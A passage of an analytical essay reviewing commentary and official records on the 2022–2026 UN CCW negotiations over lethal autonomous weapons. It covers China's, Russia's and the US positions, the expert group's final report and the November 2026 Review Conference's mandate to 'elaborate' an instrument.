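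Mako is right that the traits are cumulative. China wrote that a ban could cover systems with "all of the five characteristics". Acheson (2022) reported in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that when Canada questioned the focus on lethality in July 2022, China replied that the traits could not be separated. The fourth trait narrows the ban further. IHL already forbids weapons that kill regardless of target, so the treaty China describes would mostly outlaw weapons that are already illegal to use. Like Nunn, China named the blinding laser protocol as its model, but for a much smaller ban.

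The five traits are older than Mako's account suggests. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China first proposed them in 2018 as a definition of LAWS. Under that definition, a weapon that lacked one trait was not a LAWS. By 2022, such a weapon could be an "acceptable" autonomous weapon that states should regulate, which is a modest move towards the two-tier approach. Mako also writes that the threshold stayed the same through 2025. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the annual meeting that November does not mention the traits, so it neither confirms nor contradicts him.

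On the second tier, he writes that any system that doesn't have all five traits can be autonomous as long as "appropriate" human involvement remains. He leaves out another condition in China's 2022 paper, that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. A drone with a fixed profile and no recall link fails that condition but doesn't meet the test for a ban, so it falls into neither category. In practice the condition may not restrict much, because China would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

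### A vote that did not take place, and two correct counts

To show how consensus weakens ambitious proposals, Mako cites a draft protocol that Argentina, the Philippines and twelve other states submitted in 2023. It would have banned autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and required human oversight of the rest. He writes that the draft "was voted down accordingly". The official record, the GGE on LAWS's *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), lists it among the working papers and mentions no vote. The group decides by consensus, as Mako notes in the same post.

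The proposal failed less visibly. Because the talks required consensus, a few objectors could keep it out of the conclusions without a vote to show how many governments opposed it. Eleven of its fourteen sponsors, including Argentina, had already submitted *Draft Protocol VI* in 2022. In May 2023 the delegations negotiated their final report late into a Friday night. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, complained that the report did little more than assert that states must comply with IHL, and that its limits on targets were only suggestions.

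Mako also writes that 39 states issued a joint statement in September 2025, while other sources count 42. Both numbers are correct, because Brazil and 38 other states' *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the convention, and three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, associated themselves with it. That November the group submitted the text again as Brazil and 41 other states' *Working paper* (2025), along with two observers. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed. In total, 46 states signed or associated themselves with at least one of the two documents.

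More importantly, he wrongly describes the statement as a call for immediate negotiations on a binding instrument. The signatories called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" of "an instrument", but did not say that the instrument should be binding. They also offered to keep improving the text until the mandate ended and to leave any remaining disputes to the negotiations. This cautious wording probably helped attract countries that disagreed about a treaty. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* pointed out that fourteen NATO members took part but Britain did not. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not join either.

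### Russia's case for existing law

*No New Rules Needed*, by Mako (Articles of War, April 13, 2026), examines Russia's position, which Russia had set out most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. Russia argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon. In its view, these duties fall on people and states, so the official who assigns a mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible for it. Russia also argues that national reviews under Article 36 identify unlawful weapons before armies field them, and that machines may make fewer errors than tired or frightened soldiers. It concludes that existing law has no gap that would require a new treaty.

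Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose the form. Its list of methods includes reliable design, realistic testing, trained operators, a means of deactivation, and limits on targets, duration and area. Supporters of a two-tier treaty want many of the same measures. The 2023 report of the GGE on LAWS, which Russia allowed to pass, recommended limits on targets, duration and area "if necessary". The two sides disagree mainly about who decides when those limits are necessary and whether anyone else can check.

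Mako tested the Russian case against evidence from the war in Ukraine. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. Russian operators have hunted civilians with drones steered through fiber-optic cables, which cannot be jammed and let the operators abort an attack at any moment. Mako concludes that Russia's semi-autonomous and AI-enhanced weapons are more likely to erode compliance with the law than to improve it.

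The evidence is damning for Russia but shows little about autonomy. A person who steers a drone into a civilian has full control of the weapon and is breaking an existing rule. If anything, these attacks show that human control does not guarantee lawful conduct, which is also a problem for those who want to make human control the standard. The attacks do weaken Russia's case for relying on national enforcement. On Russia's reading, Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders have to trust the same government that is responsible for punishing its own operators.

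Sri Lanka (2023) answered the legal argument more directly, saying that states would not have needed a protocol on blinding lasers if existing principles were enough for new technology. In its paper, Russia concludes that existing law needs no additions because it already applies to LAWS. Nobody disputes that it applies, but the conclusion does not follow.

Mako's summary of the Russian papers is mostly accurate, but he omits two details. He lists the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, among the rules that Russia considers sufficient. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. He doesn't mention Russia's statement that such principles cannot be the sole ground for restricting a weapon, which removes much of the clause's force in this debate. He also omits Russia's definition of a LAWS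 as an unmanned system "other than ordnance" that works without any operator involvement. A drone that dives and explodes is arguably ordnance, so Russia could exclude it from the definition, leading to the sort of dispute over labels that Nunn wanted states to avoid.

Mako did not expect Russia to soften its position. In a June paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) still treated talk of restrictions and prohibitions as premature.

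### The United States and "good faith human judgement"

Mako wrote *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the Articles of War post on the United States, with Aasim Al-Thani of the Gulf International Forum. It appeared on May 4, two months after the expert group's March session, where the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in the rolling text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

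Like Russia, the United States bases its case on existing law, but it puts more weight on military flexibility. Washington argues that IHL already requires human judgment on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that commanders remain accountable for what their weapons do. It believes a fixed standard would hamper American forces against enemies who ignored it. The right amount of human judgment also depends on the situation. A system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city.

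Mako and Al-Thani illustrate this with an American destroyer in the Red Sea. Its crew launches a loitering munition at a suspected hostile vessel, the software tracks the target, and an operator authorizes the attack. They warn that a rigid rule of meaningful human control could force such operators to keep constant manual control. But a weapon that waits for an operator's approval would probably satisfy even a strict standard, so the difficult case is missing from their example. Most supporters of human control also don't demand constant manual control. According to Acheson, Canada said in 2022 that control over a weapon's whole life cycle did not necessarily mean real-time control.

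The phrase "good faith" had some precedent. Reaching Critical Will (2022) recorded that, under an earlier proposal by the United States and five partners, people would make certain judgments in good faith on the information they had. Such a test depends on whether the commander was honest and careful, not on whether the weapon could be controlled. A commander who sincerely and reasonably expected an empty road might meet it even if the drone hit a school bus.

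Mako and Al-Thani also leave out the American proposals for bans. In 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea submitted draft articles whose title described them as "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" based on IHL. The articles had the form of a two-tier text, but they were meant to spell out what existing law already required. The United States therefore objects to new obligations, not to listing prohibited weapons.

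The Pentagon's rules are looser than the post implies. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Mako and Al-Thani take this to mean that operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, stressed that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and that people can exercise judgment before they deploy one. On that reading, choosing the road, the hours and the target profile might satisfy the directive. The post also describes legal advisers conducting Article 36 reviews, although that article does not bind the United States. In Articles of War's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), published in June, Mako correctly called the American reviews a comparable national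 policy.

One number in the post also looks wrong. Mako and Al-Thani write that more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the March session. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots' monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, counted 41 states at that session that supported negotiations on the rolling text. Of these, 26 were new, bringing the total to 72 with the 46 from 2025. Mako and Al-Thani may have mistaken this running total for the result of one week. The total also measures support for negotiations, not for a binding standard.

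Mako and Al-Thani's main evidence against the American position comes from Gaza. Israeli officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target that the Lavender software proposed, with an error rate of 10 percent. Lavender only recommends targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but the case shows that human judgment can become a formality when software produces targets faster than people can check them. Mako had used the same case against meaningful human control in his first post. Both standards fail if a person has only twenty seconds, unless a rule sets a minimum for time or information. Mako and Al-Thani end by recommending minimum review protocols and tiered control requirements, which come close to the fixed thresholds that Washington rejects.

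American policy can also change without any negotiation. According to the post, the Pentagon resisted contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic and insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's models. The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred instead to existing policy requirements for human control. On June 5, a month after the post appeared, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) from the Washington think tank CSIS.

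## September to November 2026: the final report and the Review Conference

The expert group completed its three-year mandate in September 2026 with a report that no participating government blocked. In November the convention's parties had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty based on it. They agreed to keep working on an "instrument" until 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

### From rolling text to report

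According to Automated Decision Research, the parties asked the group in 2023 to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as well as other possible measures, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or something else, so governments that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could still draft the elements together.

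The group met for ten days in each of the three years under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador. He described the process to a preparatory committee in September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). At the second session of 2024 he introduced a draft that combined the governments' proposals, and he kept revising this "rolling text" as they commented on it. Agreement on each paragraph was provisional until the governments had agreed on all of them.

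UNODA lists a rolling text of June 5, 2026, a draft report of July 7 and a revised draft of September 3, one day before the session was due to end. In den Bosch dated the adoption to September 4, while Human Rights Watch wrote that the meeting ended in the early hours of September 5. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties in all, but consensus means only that none of those in the room objected.

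### What the delegates changed

The GGE on LAWS had circulated a provisional text on December 18, 2025, so we can see what the delegates gave up in the last nine months. Aurel Sari quotes the final description of a LAWS in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the European Journal of International Law's blog. Human Rights Watch and several delegations described the other changes.

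| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | Source for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components | Weapons and components "operating together" | EJIL: Talk! |
| Lethality | Not required | Able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" | EJIL: Talk! |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Judgment and control, exercised "directly or indirectly" | United Nations (Italy) |
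| Law to comply with | International law, "in particular IHL" | IHL only | Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | References removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Self-modification | No significant change to the mission without human intervention | Missing | United Nations (France) |
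| Modified weapons | States review significant modifications for compliance with IHL | Missing | United Nations (France) |

The report kept the two-tier structure, and France told the preparatory committee that it still combined prohibitions with regulations. But the prohibitions add little to existing law. The December draft banned the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL, and using such weapons is already illegal. Human Rights Watch described the restrictions in the final text in similar terms.

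The United States rejected the term "human control" in March, but in September it praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance. The word "indirectly" may have made the paragraphs easier for it to accept. A commander who picks the road, the hours and the target profile, and then lets the drone search without a radio link, could plausibly claim to control it indirectly.

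The most serious loss is probably the clause on self-modification. The December draft would have required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Even governments that disagreed as much as the Netherlands and China had worried about this. A related clause on reviewing modified weapons dealt with software that changes after lawyers have approved it. The American delegation told the committee that the group had run out of time on that clause.

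The narrowing of the law is harder to assess. In den Bosch described the human control requirement as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is broader than IHL alone if human rights law continues to apply in war, as many lawyers think. Human Rights Watch also objected that the delegates had removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft contains none of these words, so either a later draft added them or Human Rights Watch was comparing the report with a different version. The December draft did require those responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate its effects, which is part of what people mean by predictability.

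Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained to the committee that "a few delegations", which it didn't name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Neither account links a particular cut to a particular country.

### The new description of a LAWS

Sari called the report a diplomatic breakthrough but considered its description of a LAWS only "a mixed success". His main concern is the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". Under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that they understood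 differently. Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same, because parts can "operate together" much more loosely.

The difference matters most for networks. Suppose the drone above the road takes its target from whichever sensor has the best view, perhaps a camera on another aircraft in one attack and a ground radar in the next. On Sari's reading, the parts that make up the LAWS would change between attacks, and nobody could always list them in advance. He adds that the word "capable" could cover any sensor or program that might contribute to an attack. States might then have to conduct Article 36 reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

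He is right that the wording is looser, but "capable" is a smaller change than he suggests, since the December draft already covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target. The description also does not oblige anyone to review anything, because the report is not binding and a government can keep its own definition for its Article 36 reviews. The problem would become serious if negotiators copied the sentence into a treaty.

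The requirement that a system be able to kill may also be hard to apply. The drone above the road still qualifies, since destroying an armored vehicle can kill its crew. A C-RAM is harder to classify, because its operators use it against rockets and mortar rounds, not people, but its fire could still kill someone. Under the December draft, this question did not arise, because a LAWS remained a LAWS even if an army used it only to destroy objects.

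### Did the talks buy time?

The report's critics and at least one of its defenders agreed that it was thin. In Articles of War, *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons* conceded that the report did "little more than reiterate" existing IHL but defended its value. The title suggests that this defense rests on the time the talks gave the world to learn about these weapons.

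States have some reason to work through the unsettled questions before writing a treaty, because otherwise they might regulate the wrong things. Some of these questions are technical, such as how much a software update must change a weapon before lawyers have to review it again. India wanted governments to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home, and the United States proposed subgroups of specialists and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

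But armies keep adopting autonomous weapons while the experts deliberate. In den Bosch told Reuters (2026) in March that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments." Austria argued in September that another mandate only to deliberate would settle none of the remaining issues. More time helps regulators only if they learn faster than armies come to depend on the weapons, and the war in Ukraine makes it doubtful that they will. Nunn had made a similar argument about delay in February.

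The "Bought Time" post also described the group as concluding a "decade-long mandate", but only the 2023 mandate was ending, and the group's report recommended that the Review Conference decide on its future work. The conference then extended the work to 2028, so the post's premise no longer holds. The three newer posts in the blog's emerging technologies listing are about brain technology, not the November decision.

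Human Rights Watch agreed that the text was weak but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, which it wanted governments to start immediately. It counted 76 states in favor of negotiating, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. That majority could not force a decision under consensus. It was also short of two-thirds of all parties, or 86 states, so even the switch to voting that Rosert proposed might not have been enough.

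One difficulty with Human Rights Watch's position is that if Russia and the United States would not accept stronger wording in a non-binding report, it is unclear why they would accept it in a treaty. Supporters of negotiations seem to have regarded the agreed text as a minimum, to which they could add back what they had lost. Switzerland, for example, wanted the missing elements to remain under discussion. Opponents could just as easily treat the same text as the most they would ever concede.

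### What governments wanted next

The preparatory committee met the week after the report's adoption, and nearly every speaker praised the report. They disagreed about the next mandate.

Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted negotiations. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. If the parties merely renewed the old mandate, Panama wanted to cut the group's meetings to at most five days, and it suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, the provision on new protocols, as another option. France was willing to negotiate but would accept a weaker mandate if consensus required it.

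Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions" and still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatizing the technology. The United States did not rule out an instrument but said developing one would almost certainly take several years and more sessions each year. China and Britain asked for a mandate that everyone could accept but did not say whether it should include negotiations.

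Almost all of these states wanted to keep the talks in Geneva. South Africa supported a negotiating mandate and cautioned against moving the talks outside the convention, while Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

Pressure for a treaty continued through the autumn. At a New York forum sponsored by six governments, the ICRC and others, ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). The General Assembly also took up the subject for a fourth year. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The coalition's equivalent headline in 2025 gave the First Committee's count of 156. If the 2026 figure is also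 a First Committee count, support rose by seven states, to one short of the 164 of 2023.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Thalif Deen reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda that day, as it had at the expert group's meeting in March 2022.

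Magnus Løvold, a critic of the outcome, gives the fullest account of the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it early in the week, and about a dozen states backed a more ambitious plan with a one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, the usual mark of disagreement, around all the operative parts. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate. Others wanted "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Another sentence implied that the result would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

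On Friday afternoon a compromise text for a "framework protocol" appeared in the closed meeting. According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the convention is already a framework with protocols under it. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one legal commitment after another. The "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.

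At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text that would have them "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer committed them to a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

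News reports differed over who was responsible for the failure to begin formal negotiations. Ana-Maria Stanciuc, in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), blamed Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Løvold also blamed both countries, but the specific objections he described from the last night were Russian. He reported that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had not authorized him to accept negotiations of any kind. The evidence is therefore stronger against Russia than against the United States, though much of it comes from what delegates told a journalist about a closed meeting.

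According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the parties now have two years to propose rules that could be legally binding or optional. Negotiators told NPR that this was better than nothing, while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement". That goes a little too far, because each mandate has brought the group closer to drafting an actual agreement. The parties asked the group for "possible measures" in 2021, for elements of an instrument in 2023, and for an instrument in 2026. But a voluntary code of conduct would also satisfy the 2026 mandate, and Russia or any other party can still veto a protocol.

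Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to act outside the convention. Human Rights Watch had recommended this in 2022, and Nunn thought it might prove necessary. The September statements suggest that it would be hard to form a coalition to do so. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate as much as Austria did, but it had warned two months earlier that moving the talks to other forums would deepen the divisions.
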